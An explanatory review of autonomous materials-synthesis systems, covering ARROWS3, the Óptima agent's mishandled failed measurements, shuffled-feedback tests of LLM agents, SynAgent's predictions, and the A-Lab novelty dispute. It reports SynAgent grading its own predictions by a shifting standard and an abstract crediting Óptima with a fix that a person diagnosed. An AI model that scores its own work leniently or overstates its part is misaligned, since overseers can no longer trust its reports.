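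D-optimal design, a classical statistical method that picks the runs expected to be most informative, needed 165 runs to find all ten routes, but it found three of them in its first 12. ARROWS3 was slower at the start because it had to collect data on reactions first. A laboratory that wants a single working recipe would care more about those first runs. Part of the team's reply to this concern was that finding all ten routes makes a lucky result less likely.

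Once ARROWS3 had recorded enough reactions, it used them to choose better routes. In runs 30 to 34, it recorded that BaO and CuO form BaCuO₂, which then reacts with Y₂O₃ to give Y₂BaCuO₅, a compound that barely reacts further. It then avoided those pairs and found three clean routes between runs 38 and 43. But it did not determine how 23 other pairs behave. When two of three powders react first, they are used up before the third can react with either one, so the experiment doesn't show how those pairs would have reacted. And if two reactions happen within the same 100 °C step, the algorithm cannot determine which came first.

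The team also let ARROWS3 choose live experiments for two metastable targets. With Na₂Te₃Mo₃O₁₆, the first four sets of powders gave none of the target because they formed an intermediate whose conversion to the target would have absorbed energy. The 16th experiment avoided that intermediate and gave 62% of the target, although the driving force left for the last step was only 8 meV per atom. The same driving force was considered too small for CaFe₂P₂O₉, so a low value suggests that a synthesis may fail but doesn't establish that it will.

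For LiTiOPO₄, the eighth set gave 54%, just over the threshold. Both targets reached high purity only after people added steps. Doubling the hold to eight hours took the first target to 94%, and ball milling before heating removed all detectable impurities from LiTiOPO₄.

Sharing a furnace makes this kind of learning harder. When ARROWS3 proposes several runs at once, it finishes in fewer batches but uses more samples, because it has fewer chances to update its ranking. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes self-driving laboratories from software that proposes a recipe once by their replanning after each outcome. *CondMSP* (2026) chooses among sets of powders and heating steps for each target under a fixed budget of trials and furnace capacity, and predicts which heating stages can share a furnace.

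Another extension fills the reaction database in advance. Szymanski, Nevatia and colleagues (2023) suggested in the preprint of the ARROWS3 paper, *Autonomous decision making for solid-state synthesis of inorganic materials*, that autonomous laboratories could build a shared database of pairwise reactions covering much of the periodic table. *The Precursor Genome* (2026) has begun to do this on the A-Lab itself, by heating powders two at a time instead of inferring the pairwise reactions from mixtures of three or four. The project mixes each pair to contain equal amounts of the two metals and heats it at two-thirds of the lower melting point. This shows whether the two powders react at that temperature, but ARROWS3 also needs the temperature at which they start to react, because the order in which pairs react determines which intermediate forms first.

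## When a failed measurement is mistaken for a bad result

ARROWS3 could learn from failed recipes because the X-ray patterns usually showed which compounds had formed instead. When an instrument fails and returns nothing, the software still needs a way to record the failure, and a wrong entry can do more harm than a blank. La Agente Óptima's droplet campaign is unusually well documented because Möller and colleagues published each stage, including the entries that went wrong.

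### The 180° entries on RAISE

The campaign ran on RAISE, a platform that mixes liquids, puts a droplet on a surface and measures its contact angle (the angle between the surface and the edge of the droplet) from a camera image. A droplet that spreads out has a small angle and one that beads up has a large angle. At 180°, a droplet would barely touch the surface. The team asked Óptima for a mixture of water, ethanol and sodium dodecyl sulfate (SDS, a common detergent) with a contact angle of 65° ± 1°.

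Óptima took two starting mixtures from the literature, which measured 71.4° and 72.7°. One of its subagents wrote a program that passed each result to a Bayesian optimiser and ran whatever the optimiser suggested next. The program recorded every failure, whatever its cause, as an angle of 180°.

The rule first took effect when the optimiser proposed 60% ethanol. RAISE works from two stock solutions and could guarantee at most half the concentration of each, so it rejected the mixture. The operator had not mentioned this limit. The optimiser received 180° as the result, and its next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. After the operator explained the limit, Óptima capped ethanol at 50% and started a second campaign with the 13 valid results, leaving out the false 180°. Within two runs the optimiser reached 68.6° at 32% ethanol, the best angle so far.

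Then two more evaluations failed, both at 30 to 36% ethanol, close to that best result. RAISE could make these mixtures, but it returned a recommendation to repeat the experiment instead of an angle. The program recorded 180° for both. In the optimiser's data, two mixtures much like its best one now appeared not to wet the surface at all.

The failures came mainly from the shifted backlight, which kept the image software from finding the droplet's outline. Óptima had not identified this cause when it reviewed the results and proposed treating a failed measurement as missing data. The new program would repeat the same mixture up to twice, then drop it without submitting an angle if the measurement kept failing. The operator approved, and a third campaign started from the 18 valid results. All five of its runs returned an angle, the best being 68.1°.

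Time was running out, so the operator allowed one last experiment. Óptima chose 50% ethanol with 0.75% SDS without using the optimiser. This gave 67.8°, the closest of the 27 evaluations to 65°.

### How one false value can reverse a ranking

A small invented example shows why the 180° entries mattered so much. Suppose that a program predicts the angle of an untested mixture by averaging earlier results, each weighted by one divided by its distance in percentage points of ethanol. It has three valid results: 72.7° at 14% ethanol, 70.0° at 24% and 68.6° at 32%. For a new mixture at 34%, the distances are 20, 10 and 2, so the prediction is

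(72.7/20 + 70.0/10 + 68.6/2) ÷ (1/20 + 1/10 + 1/2) = 69.1°.

The same calculation for a 10% ethanol mixture gives 71.7°. The program would correctly choose the 34% mixture, whose result is nearer to the target of 65°.

If a failed measurement at 36% ethanol is then recorded as 180°, the prediction for 34% jumps to 117.3°, while the prediction for 10%, much further from the false value, rises only to 81.9°. The program now ranks the 10% mixture higher, although it is worse, and will keep choosing from the wrong end of the range.

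Óptima's optimiser used a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth surface through the results and also relies most on nearby ones, so the numbers would differ but the effect would be similar. A further problem arises if the software rescales results by their standard deviation before fitting, as such packages commonly do. Thirteen angles within a few degrees of 71° have a standard deviation of a degree or two. Adding one value of 180° raises it to nearly 30°, so a real improvement of 2° then looks negligible.

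The campaign offers some evidence that this happened. The optimiser avoided the middle of the ethanol range for eight runs and moved there as soon as the false entry was gone. Óptima lowered the ethanol limit at the same time, so removing the entry may not fully explain the move, but a lower limit alone is unlikely to send a search towards more ethanol.

### The abstract and the body of the Óptima paper

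In their abstract, Möller and colleagues write that Óptima "identified and corrected a mid-run measurement failure", which brought the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°, "just outside" the target. Their detailed account supports a narrower claim, because the agent corrected only how its program recorded failures, while the experimentalist found the physical cause. Möller and colleagues do not report whether anybody moved the backlight back, and since no measurement failed in the third campaign, the new retry rule was never triggered.

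The fix also accounts for little of the improvement. The last mixture improved on the first by 3.6°, but the optimiser had gained 2.8° of that before the two measurements failed. The remaining 0.9° is smaller than the 2.2° spread RAISE got when it measured one mixture three times (73.6°, 73.4° and 71.4°). The fix may well have improved the search, but the results cannot show that it did.

"Just outside" is also generous, because the target window ended at 66° and the final result missed its centre by 2.8°, almost three times the tolerance. According to the abstract, Óptima "correctly inferred" that the target was probably out of reach with these ingredients. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on one measurement at the edge of the permitted range. The team did not repeat the best mixture in this session, although Óptima had recommended doing so before drawing a chemical conclusion.

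The failures also influenced Óptima's last choice. It kept SDS at 0.75% partly to avoid higher SDS concentrations, where the two measurements had failed. If the backlight caused those failures, they were no reason to avoid that region. Óptima had stopped the optimiser from treating the failures as chemistry but, because it didn't know about the backlight, it still partly treated them that way itself.

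### When a blank is the wrong entry

Missing data is the right label for a fault unrelated to the sample. But suppose that mixtures rich in ethanol had spread so flat that the camera could never find their outline. With no entry, the optimiser's model would not change, and the optimiser would probably suggest a nearly identical mixture next. Óptima's rule would not prevent this, because it limits repeats of one mixture but not the number of similar mixtures. A common remedy is to fit a second model that predicts the chance of a successful measurement, so that the optimiser can avoid mixtures that are likely to fail without being given a false angle.

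Impossible experiments need separate treatment, because the software should never propose them. Möller and colleagues describe a computational search for porous materials in which 15 of the first 30 evaluations went to combinations of building blocks that cannot fit together. The program scored these as zero. Óptima detected the problem and, with the operator's agreement, rebuilt the list of candidates to include only workable combinations. All 50 further evaluations succeeded. However, the new list covered only one of the seven network shapes in the original search. The other six had produced no valid results, so the search dropped them with no evidence of how good they were.

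A search for cobalt catalysts repeated the RAISE mistake more directly. Óptima's program submitted a severe penalty as an observation whenever a calculation failed, which happened in eight of 14 cases. Seven calculations had not reached a final molecular shape, and the eighth ran out of time. All six successes had the same short ethylene bridge between their two phosphorus atoms. Eight of the optimiser's next ten suggestions were ethylene compounds, although these made up only a quarter of the candidates.

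Möller and colleagues call this the correct response to the data, which it was if the aim was to finish calculations. But a catalyst can be excellent even if its calculation fails, and the optimiser had received a terrible score for each failure. After the budget was used up, Óptima correctly identified the failures as computational and recommended better starting structures instead of more searching.

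### Failed analyses in the flow-chemistry campaign

On RoboChem-Flex, Óptima kept failed analyses out of the model. The platform measures yield by fluorine NMR, in which a peak's position identifies the product and its area gives the amount. Its analysis software rejects any product peak wider than 0.2 parts per million, because a broad peak suggests a poor measurement. Three runs failed this test, all from suggestions 17 and 19, which the robot repeated until an analysis passed.

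| Suggestion | Attempt | Peak width (ppm) | Calculated yield | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 0.331 | 25.0% | No |
| 17 | 2 | 0.105 | 48.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 1 | 0.173 | 20.2% | Yes |
| 19 | 1 | 0.278 | 27.0% | No |
| 19 | 2 | 0.215 | 25.7% | No |
| 19 | 3 | 0.110 | 45.1% | Yes |

The rejected runs looked like ordinary mediocre results, so the error would have been harder to spot than an angle of 180°. If the program had submitted them, the optimiser would have received yields of 25 to 27% where the repeats gave 45 to 49%, in what was then the most productive region of the search.

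People made the decisions that saved these points. After the first failure, Óptima stopped and listed three options, and the operator chose a repeat. After suggestion 19 failed twice, Óptima fetched the analysis log, found the width limit and recommended giving up on those conditions, since a third attempt might pass by chance. The operator asked for one more try, and it passed.

Óptima's concern about chance was reasonable. For suggestion 19, two attempts gave yields of about 26% and the third gave 45%, and the campaign kept the third because its peak was narrow. A wider peak normally keeps the same area, so broadening alone should not have lowered the yield this much. Something must also have reduced the signal. An air bubble in the detector could both broaden the peak and reduce the signal, in which case the 45% figure is more accurate. But Óptima also lists uneven mixing as a possible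 cause. If the reaction itself sometimes makes less product, the low yields were real, and excluding them makes the conditions look more dependable than they are. Repeating the runs that passed would have helped to show which explanation was right.

Suggestion 18 is also suspect. Its peak was well over 50% wider than those of the two good repeats, and its yield was the lowest in the table. But the width was under the limit, and the result went into the model without a second attempt. The yield may have been low simply because the conditions were poor.

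The analysis software also treated a slightly broad peak more strictly than a missing one. It passed the first and last runs of the 20-run campaign despite finding no product in either, and the program submitted the last run to the optimiser as valid. Óptima later attributed the zero in the last run to 25% light being too weak to drive the reaction. That may be true, but the entry would have been the same if the instrument had missed the product peak.

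An earlier mistake could easily have filled the record with false zeros. The instrument rejected Óptima's first request because of its acquisition time, 1.64 seconds, and the error message listed the permitted values. Óptima changed the time to 1.6 seconds. The operator then noticed that the actual fault was a missing instruction to measure fluorine, so the instrument had defaulted to hydrogen, which has different permitted times. With Óptima's change, the instrument would probably have accepted the request, measured hydrogen instead of fluorine, and detected no product. Óptima had noticed the default beforehand, but had suggested checking it with the laboratory only after the first result.

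### Whether agents use the results they receive

A Bayesian optimiser relies on every measurement it receives, so a false one misleads it. A language model that picks experiments directly could have the opposite weakness and make little use of the measurements. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this by deliberately giving agents false results.

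Their agent had to find genes that, when switched off in human cells, change a property such as the production of an immune signal. In each of five rounds, it chose 128 genes from more than 18,000, and the researchers looked up the outcomes in published datasets instead of running experiments. In one version, the agent saw the true outcomes after each round. In the other, the researchers shuffled the outcomes among the genes, so the values were the same overall but no longer matched the genes. An agent that learns from its results should do much worse in the second version.

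The table compares the average number of useful genes, or hits, found over five repeats using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the number found by random selection.

| Dataset | True results | Shuffled results | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23.8 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 26.0 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 35.0 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 |

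Shuffling the results made almost no difference. Across Claude and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B, the agent found more hits with shuffled results than with real ones in nine of 15 comparisons. Claude still beat random selection on four of the five datasets, so it had some useful knowledge of genes, but apparently it had this before the first round. Gupta and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the models do not use feedback to design experiments.

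The results were probably informative enough to learn from, because linear UCB, a simple statistical method that scores candidates much as Bayesian optimisation does, beat Claude on all five datasets and found 110 hits on the first. The shuffling test was narrow in scope, however. It used gene data and no chemistry, the agents had no tools, and its strongest model dates from 2024.

Newer models seem to respond to results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) revisited the question with gene screens by hiding which earlier choices had been hits, and every language model tested did worse without that information. A system trained specifically to adapt to feedback still did better than the general models. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) found no clear advantage for a language model that repeatedly revised its search strategy as results arrived over one that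 made a single recommendation. The repeated version scored 0.590 on the main ranking measure and the single recommendation 0.600, a difference well within the uncertainty, though the paper cautions that this does not prove the two are equivalent.

These findings are compatible because a model may interpret its results correctly and still gain little from them if there are few results or its first guess was already good. A model that uses its results can also be misled by false ones, so the 180° problem becomes more relevant to language-model agents as models improve.

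Óptima's last RAISE experiment shows how hard it is to tell from a single campaign whether an agent has learned anything. The jump to 50% ethanol fits the trend in the data, but Óptima had read before the first run that adding ethanol lowers the contact angle, so it could have suggested this without seeing any results. Only the SDS level clearly came from the campaign's results.

### SynAgent, which predicts before it measures

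Making an agent commit to a prediction before each run is a better way to see whether it learns. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes SynAgent, which does this in a physical laboratory in Japan. SynAgent uses GPT-5.5 and keeps a written account of its hypotheses about the process. Half of its runs test conditions that should work according to this account ("verify" proposals), and the other half test conditions that should fail ("falsify" proposals). This is meant to stop the model from collecting only evidence that agrees with its first hypothesis.

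SynAgent's task was to grow thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material, by choosing only the temperature of the surface on which the film grows. It had to maximise the ratio of two X-ray diffraction peaks, which is high when lithium and cobalt sit in separate, alternating layers. SynAgent wrote its own code to extract the ratio, and Takahara and colleagues report that the values agreed with manual analysis. This agreement matters because software can misread a diffraction pattern, as the A-Lab's did.

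SynAgent first predicted that 600 °C would be nearly ideal, but the prediction failed completely, with a ratio of 0.001. The agent concluded that the best temperature was lower and tested 700 °C, expecting it to fail. The film there was well ordered, with a ratio of 35.6, so the agent instead proposed a threshold between 600 and 700 °C. In its tenth run, it predicted a ratio of 0.2 at 650 °C and measured 54.9. It then concentrated on temperatures just above that, and its best film, at 670 °C, had a ratio of 61.6.

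Each surprise changed what the agent did next, which is decent evidence that it used its results. The 600 °C result also looks like a failure of the film rather than the measurement, since every film grown at or below 630 °C had a ratio under 0.1. The campaign had no control with shuffled results, but the agent's initial expectation was wrong, so it cannot simply have remembered the answer.

The search was not especially efficient, though. After two runs, 600 °C had failed and 700 °C had worked, so a rule that always tests the midpoint would have tried 650 °C in the third run. SynAgent tried it in the tenth. In between, it extended the upper range to 740 °C and ran several films at 250 to 500 °C that it predicted would fail. Those runs mapped the process more fully, but once 600 °C had failed and the agent had placed the threshold above it, failure at 250 °C was very easy to predict. An agent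 that chooses its own tests can satisfy a rule about seeking failure by picking conditions that are almost certain to fail.

The agent also judged its own predictions, counting 15 of 18 as supported and three as refuted. Readers can check these verdicts because the agent committed to a number beforehand, which is an advantage over an explanation written afterwards. But its standard for failure changed. It predicted that the film would fail at 700 °C, measured a ratio of 35.6 and counted the prediction as refuted. Near the end, it predicted failure at 750 °C, measured 40.9 and counted the prediction as supported. By then it had seen ratios above 60, so "fail" had come to mean worse than the best films instead of disordered. The change makes sense in context, but it means that the 15 supported predictions were not all held to the same test. Takahara and colleagues could remove this doubt by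 setting a numerical margin before the campaign and using a short script to compare each prediction with the measurement.

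## The dispute over the A-Lab's reported successes

On 29 November 2023, the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that their laboratory had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted (71%) in 17 days. Within days, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, objected on X that the X-ray data did not support the claim. VentureBeat reported that he also sent a letter to *Nature*. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then offered to work with him on a full analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024).

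*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In January 2026, almost 26 months after the original paper, *Nature* published a correction that lowered the number of reported successes to 36 of 57 and removed the word "novel" from the title.

The A-Lab team originally claimed that the lab had made its target compounds and that nobody had made them before. A diffraction pattern can often show that a crucible contained the target, but whether the compound was new depends on the literature and on what counts as the same compound. The critics rejected both claims for most of the targets. The team eventually gave up the claim of novelty but defended most of the syntheses.

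### How the A-Lab decided that it had made a target

The A-Lab team chose target compounds missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard collection of about 200,000 experimentally determined structures. The lab therefore had no measured patterns of its targets to compare with, and its software had to calculate what each pattern should look like.

The calculation started from a structure in the Materials Project database. Szymanski and colleagues compared 11,519 of the database's structures with measured ones and found that the calculated volumes were 4.3% too large on average. A set of neural networks corrected the volumes and reduced the average error to 1.78%, or about 0.6% along each axis. For each phase, the software then simulated 200 patterns with random strain, impurity peaks and poor crystallinity, and used them to train the network that identified the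 products.

The automated Rietveld refinement came next. A refinement program assumes a mixture of phases, calculates the pattern this mixture should give, and adjusts quantities such as the phase amounts, the spacing of the atoms and the grain size until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. A common measure of the mismatch is

R = √[Σ w(y_obs − y_calc)² ÷ Σ w y_obs²],

where y_obs and y_calc are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle and w gives more weight to the more certain measurements. In the A-Lab, a program trained by reinforcement learning decided what to adjust next and earned a reward for lowering R.

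The team trained this program on eight patterns of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃. They tested it on three mixtures of Li₂CO₃ and MnO₂, and it recovered the true proportions of 56% and 44% reasonably well. Many of the A-Lab's targets were much harder, with three or four metals, irregular structures and several by-products, so the test gives little idea of how well the program handled them.

A low R also does not prove that the assumed phases are the right ones, because the program fits only the phases included in the model. Leeman and colleagues point out that slightly wrong peak shapes can raise the mismatch as much as a peak missing from the model, which is a far more serious error. The A-Lab's program could also stretch or shrink a structure by up to 10% before the software reset it. Calculated structures need some freedom because their volumes are a little off, but 10% is many times the remaining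 error, so the peaks of a wrong model could shift to match those of another compound.

When the automatic fit was poor, Szymanski and colleagues refined the pattern themselves. If they suspected disorder, meaning that two or more elements share the same sites at random, they replaced the predicted structure with a disordered version. They counted the result as a success if this version kept the target's crystal structure and overall composition.

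The count of 41 was also generous because it included targets that never passed the A-Lab's own 50% threshold. Leeman and colleagues list 36 compounds above the threshold and seven below it in the original data. People had to reheat the samples for two of the 36, so the 41 credited to the A-Lab consisted of 34 majority products and seven minority ones.

### Mg₃NiO₄, ordered and disordered

Most of the dispute concerns disorder, and the magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the rock salt structure, in which metal and oxygen atoms alternate in all three directions. Magnesium and nickel ions are nearly the same size, so they can replace each other in any proportion. The two oxides therefore form a solid solution, a single crystal structure whose composition can vary continuously.

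The Materials Project predicted an ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄. Its repeating unit is a cube with nickel at the corners and magnesium at the centres of the faces. In the disordered form, each of these sites has a 25% chance of holding nickel and a 75% chance of holding magnesium. Both forms have the same composition, and their atoms sit in almost the same positions.

X-rays can tell these two apart. The strength of a diffraction peak depends on a sum over the atoms, in which each atom adds or subtracts according to its position. For the peak that the ordered structure should show at about 21.1°, the oxygen atoms cancel out and the metals give

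F = f(corner) + f(face 1) − f(face 2) − f(face 3),

where f is roughly the number of electrons in the atom. In the ordered structure, this is 28 + 12 − 12 − 12 = 16. In the disordered structure, all four sites have the same average value, so F is zero and the peak disappears. The intensity depends on F², and a rough estimate puts the ordered peak at more than a tenth of the strongest peak in the pattern, which would be easy to see.

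Leeman and colleagues show that the A-Lab's pattern has no such peak. In the structure file that the A-Lab team supplied with its fit, magnesium and nickel also share sites, so both sides agree that the sample was disordered.

Its composition was about right. In a solid solution, the length of the repeating unit changes almost linearly with the composition, which chemists call Vegard's law. The length is 4.214 ångströms for magnesium oxide, 4.1718 for nickel oxide and 4.2031 for the sample, so the share of nickel was

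(4.214 − 4.2031) ÷ (4.214 − 4.1718) = 0.26,

close to the 25% in the recipe. But the whole range from pure magnesium oxide to pure nickel oxide spans only 1% of the length. The average error left in the A-Lab's calculated structures, 0.6%, covers more than half of that range. Software that compared the pattern with a calculated structure would therefore have struggled to tell Mg₃NiO₄ from a solid with twice as much nickel, even though a careful refinement can do it.

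Disorder is also what a hot furnace should produce. Random mixing increases entropy, which lowers the free energy by kT for every unit of entropy k. Half of the atoms in Mg₃NiO₄ are metals, so at 1,000 °C, where kT is about 110 meV, perfectly random mixing contributes

½ × 110 × (0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75) ≈ −31 meV per atom.

Forming the ordered compound from the two oxides releases only 11 meV per atom in calculations, so a disordered product is not evidence that the predicted ordered compound is stable.

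During the campaign, the A-Lab's own software recorded that MgO and NiO react between 800 and 900 °C to form MgNiO₂, the rock-salt solid solution with equal amounts of the two metals. At that stage, Mg₃NiO₄ counted as a failure, and it became a success only after people reground and reheated the powder. The extra treatment probably just evened out a mixture of magnesium-rich and nickel-rich grains.

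In the table of earlier literature that accompanies the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues match Mg₃NiO₄ to a 1992 study, in which researchers made most of the series from 6% to 86% nickel by heating at 1,200 °C and cooling rapidly. Szymanski's team therefore made the compound only if a disordered version counts in place of the predicted arrangement, and the disordered version was not new.

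### Compounds whose order X-rays can barely detect

Ordering is easy to detect in Mg₃NiO₄ because nickel has 16 more electrons than magnesium. In Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, tin and antimony differ by only one electron. Other things being equal, the extra peaks from ordering would be about 256 times weaker than for a difference of 16, and lead, with 82 electrons, dominates the pattern. Leeman and colleagues found the calculated patterns of the ordered and disordered versions almost identical. They could fit the measured pattern with the disordered version, known since 1986, plus some leftover tin oxide.

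They raise the same objection to four other lead antimony oxides on the A-Lab's list, all of which have known disordered versions. Their argument has a small flaw, because they say hafnium also scatters X-rays much as antimony does. Hafnium has 72 electrons and antimony has 51, so ordering of these two elements should be easier to detect, though the lead would still make it difficult.

Ordering creates no new peaks in MgTi₂NiO₆ and changes the existing ones only slightly. In MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, it creates a new peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

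One diffraction peak of Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ should be 59% as strong as the tallest peak if magnesium and nickel are ordered, and 33% as strong if they are disordered. The A-Lab's ordered model greatly overestimated the strength of this peak, which is evidence against ordering. A 1995 paper had already described the disordered compound.

These differences come from the physics of the measurement, so a better neural network using the same scans would not solve the problem. For some targets, the correct output would have been that the pattern fits two versions equally well, but the A-Lab could not record this. Its loop either counted a target as made or tried another recipe. A false success does more damage than a false failure because it ends the search, and nothing later in the loop would reveal the mistake.

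### Whether the targets were made

Leeman and colleagues sorted the problems that they found in the 36 majority products into four types.

| Problem | Compounds affected (of 36) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 | KBaPrWO₆ |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
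| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

The types overlap, and together they cover 35 of the 36 compounds. The exception is CaFe₂P₂O₉, the target that the A-Lab rescued with a new combination of powders. When Leeman and colleagues included the seven minority products, they found significant problems with 42 of the 43 compounds.

Sixteen compounds have no evidence of order but also no very poor fit. For most of these, as for Mg₃NiO₄, the critics think that the A-Lab made the known disordered version. For the eighteen compounds with very poor fits, the critics doubt that the diffraction pattern supports the target in any form. The remaining two are CaFe₂P₂O₉ and MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, which was already known. So only about half of the list was in dispute over whether the pattern fitted the target at all. For the rest, the disagreement was mainly over whether a disordered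 version counts as the target.

A poor fit can hide a sample's true composition, as with Ba₂ZrSnO₆. The A-Lab's model left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues fitted all the obvious peaks with four known phases: BaSnO₃ (44% by weight), BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ (21%) and the unreacted starting powders SnO₂ and ZrO₂. BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ is the disordered version of the target. If their fit is right, the sample did contain a version of the target, but less than half the amount the A-Lab's threshold required.

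The composition of the A-Lab's K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ is uncertain. The A-Lab's fit to the X-ray diffraction pattern missed several peaks, all of which belong to chromium oxide, so some of the chromium never reacted. The other peaks fit K₂Ti₂(PO₄)₃, a known compound without chromium. Titanium and chromium have 22 and 24 electrons, so the pattern can barely show how much chromium entered the phosphate. The intended compound does exist, since the A-Lab team cites a 2002 report of it, and some of it may well have formed. Measuring the elements in single grains with an electron microscope would show whether it did. The team used such a measurement to explain why the synthesis of CaCr₂P₂O₉ failed, but the later re-analysis of the successes relied on X-ray diffraction.

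The critics' analysis also has weaknesses. Without the raw data, they extracted the patterns from published figures. Their software could not follow the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the values by adding the calculated curve to the plotted difference, which they acknowledge gives poorer data than the original. They refined only some of the 43 patterns, and for many others they list known phases that might match. A model with four phases also has more adjustable quantities than a model with one, so it should fit better. This matters less for Ba₂ZrSnO₆, because two of the four phases are powders that the A-Lab had put into the crucible.

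Leeman and colleagues argue that the burden of proof lay with the A-Lab team, which is a fair standard for a claim of new compounds. They call the A-Lab's approach positive testing, in which researchers look for evidence of the expected compound without checking whether known compounds explain the pattern equally well.

The critics' alternative success rate, 3 out of 58 or 5%, is too harsh as a measure of whether the A-Lab can make materials. It counts only CaFe₂P₂O₉, MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ as successes, and every disordered version as a failure. It also leaves out MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, which the critics' own table lists as correctly identified. However, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ was one of the two compounds that needed human help, so it should not count towards the autonomous campaign.

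### The team's first replies

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the two leaders of the A-Lab project, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World quotes him as conceding that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He added that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve, not what a person could do with its data.

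The critics said that many of the phases the A-Lab identified were wrong, which is more serious than a low-quality refinement. An early autonomous system could reasonably produce a refinement with the right phases in slightly wrong amounts. Palgrave described the fitting as "completely novice human level" and blamed it for misidentified compounds. Ceder's group also maintained that the A-Lab can quickly establish whether a substance can be made, leaving chemists to improve the synthesis afterwards. Leeman and colleagues rejected this because showing that a substance can be made depends on identifying it correctly.

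In Chemistry World, Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was on neither team, called the approach "very interesting" and worthy of high-level publication, but she agreed that the software had mistaken substituted variants of one structure for separate new compounds. She noted that this is less of a problem with molecules because their packing and structure usually change obviously with composition. For solids, she thought a knowledgeable person would have to check the data until software could handle elements that share sites.

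### Whether the compounds were new

Szymanski and colleagues did try to exclude known compounds. They started with structures that the Materials Project marks as "theoretical", meaning that they do not appear in the ICSD. They removed every composition found in a text-mined set of syntheses from more than 24,000 publications or in a large handbook of inorganic substances. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 were stable in air according to the calculations. The team then chose targets whose starting powders were easy to get.

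Many known compounds still got through. One reason is that the Materials Project contains only ordered structures, so the ordered version of a known disordered compound looks new. Another is probably that chemists write formulas in ways a search can easily miss. MgTi₂NiO₆ and Ni₀.₅Mg₀.₅TiO₃ are the same composition, and papers on solid solutions often give a whole series as one formula with a variable, such as NiₚMg₁₋ₚO.

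The corrected supplement lists the earlier reports that the team found for all 57 remaining targets, covering both the same compounds and closely related ones.

| Outcome in the supplement | Earlier literature found | No earlier literature found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed as made | 38 | 4 | 42 |
| Listed as failed | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| All targets | 44 | 13 | 57 |

The 42 compounds in the top row include the two that people made by reheating and the four that the team later classed as inconclusive. At most four of the 36 confirmed compounds can therefore be new to science: CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄.

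The critics dispute all of these results. They call the fits for the two tungsten compounds so poor that they are meaningless, and say much the same about Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. The calculated pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate, so the data cannot show that calcium entered the crystal. Szymanski and colleagues themselves note that this compound probably belongs to a larger known family.

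The table also weakens the claim that the A-Lab is good at making predicted compounds. The supplement lists 38 of the 44 targets with earlier literature as made (86%), compared with four of the 13 without any (31%). Some of this gap is unsurprising, because a compound that somebody has already made must be possible to make. The team may also have searched harder for precedents of the compounds that critics had questioned. The earlier literature is sometimes only loosely related to the target. The entry for La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for example, refers to LaMnO₃, which the A-Lab made instead. Even so, the overall success rate mostly reflects compounds that chemists had already made in some form, so it is a poor guide to how often the A-Lab would succeed with compounds nobody has made.

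The supplement's notes on about half of the 42 compounds listed as made describe previously reported structures in which two elements share a site. This evidence, from the A-Lab team's own search, supports the critics' most frequent objection.

The team argues that disordered versions should count as successes because the calculations cannot represent a site that is part magnesium and part nickel, so predictions have to use an ordered version instead. That is a reasonable way to screen for compositions worth trying. Leeman and colleagues reply that order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, so a prediction about the ordered compound may not hold for the disordered one.

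Neither position supports the original claim that the A-Lab made a new compound. If atomic order does not matter, the A-Lab made Mg₃NiO₄ with human help, but other chemists had made it by 1992. If atomic order does matter, the predicted Mg₃NiO₄ may be a new compound, but nobody made it.

Three compounds are better evidence for the predictions. According to the supplement, CaFe₂P₂O₉ matches crocobelonite, a mineral whose discoverers published it after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper. Another group published Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ in September 2022. A paper on MnAgO₂ dates from 2007, but the compound's structure entered the ICSD only in 2021. Google DeepMind, which helped screen the targets, used a 2021 copy of the ICSD. Leeman and colleagues accept that a prediction has succeeded when other chemists later find the compound.

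### What changed in January 2026

In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues write that their claims of novelty were "subject to misinterpretation", because they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. This is a generous description of the original wording. The 2023 title referred to the "accelerated synthesis of novel materials", which most chemists would take to mean materials that nobody had made before. The corrected title refers to "inorganic materials" instead, but the copy of the corrected paper in PubMed Central still has a one-line summary stating that the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds".

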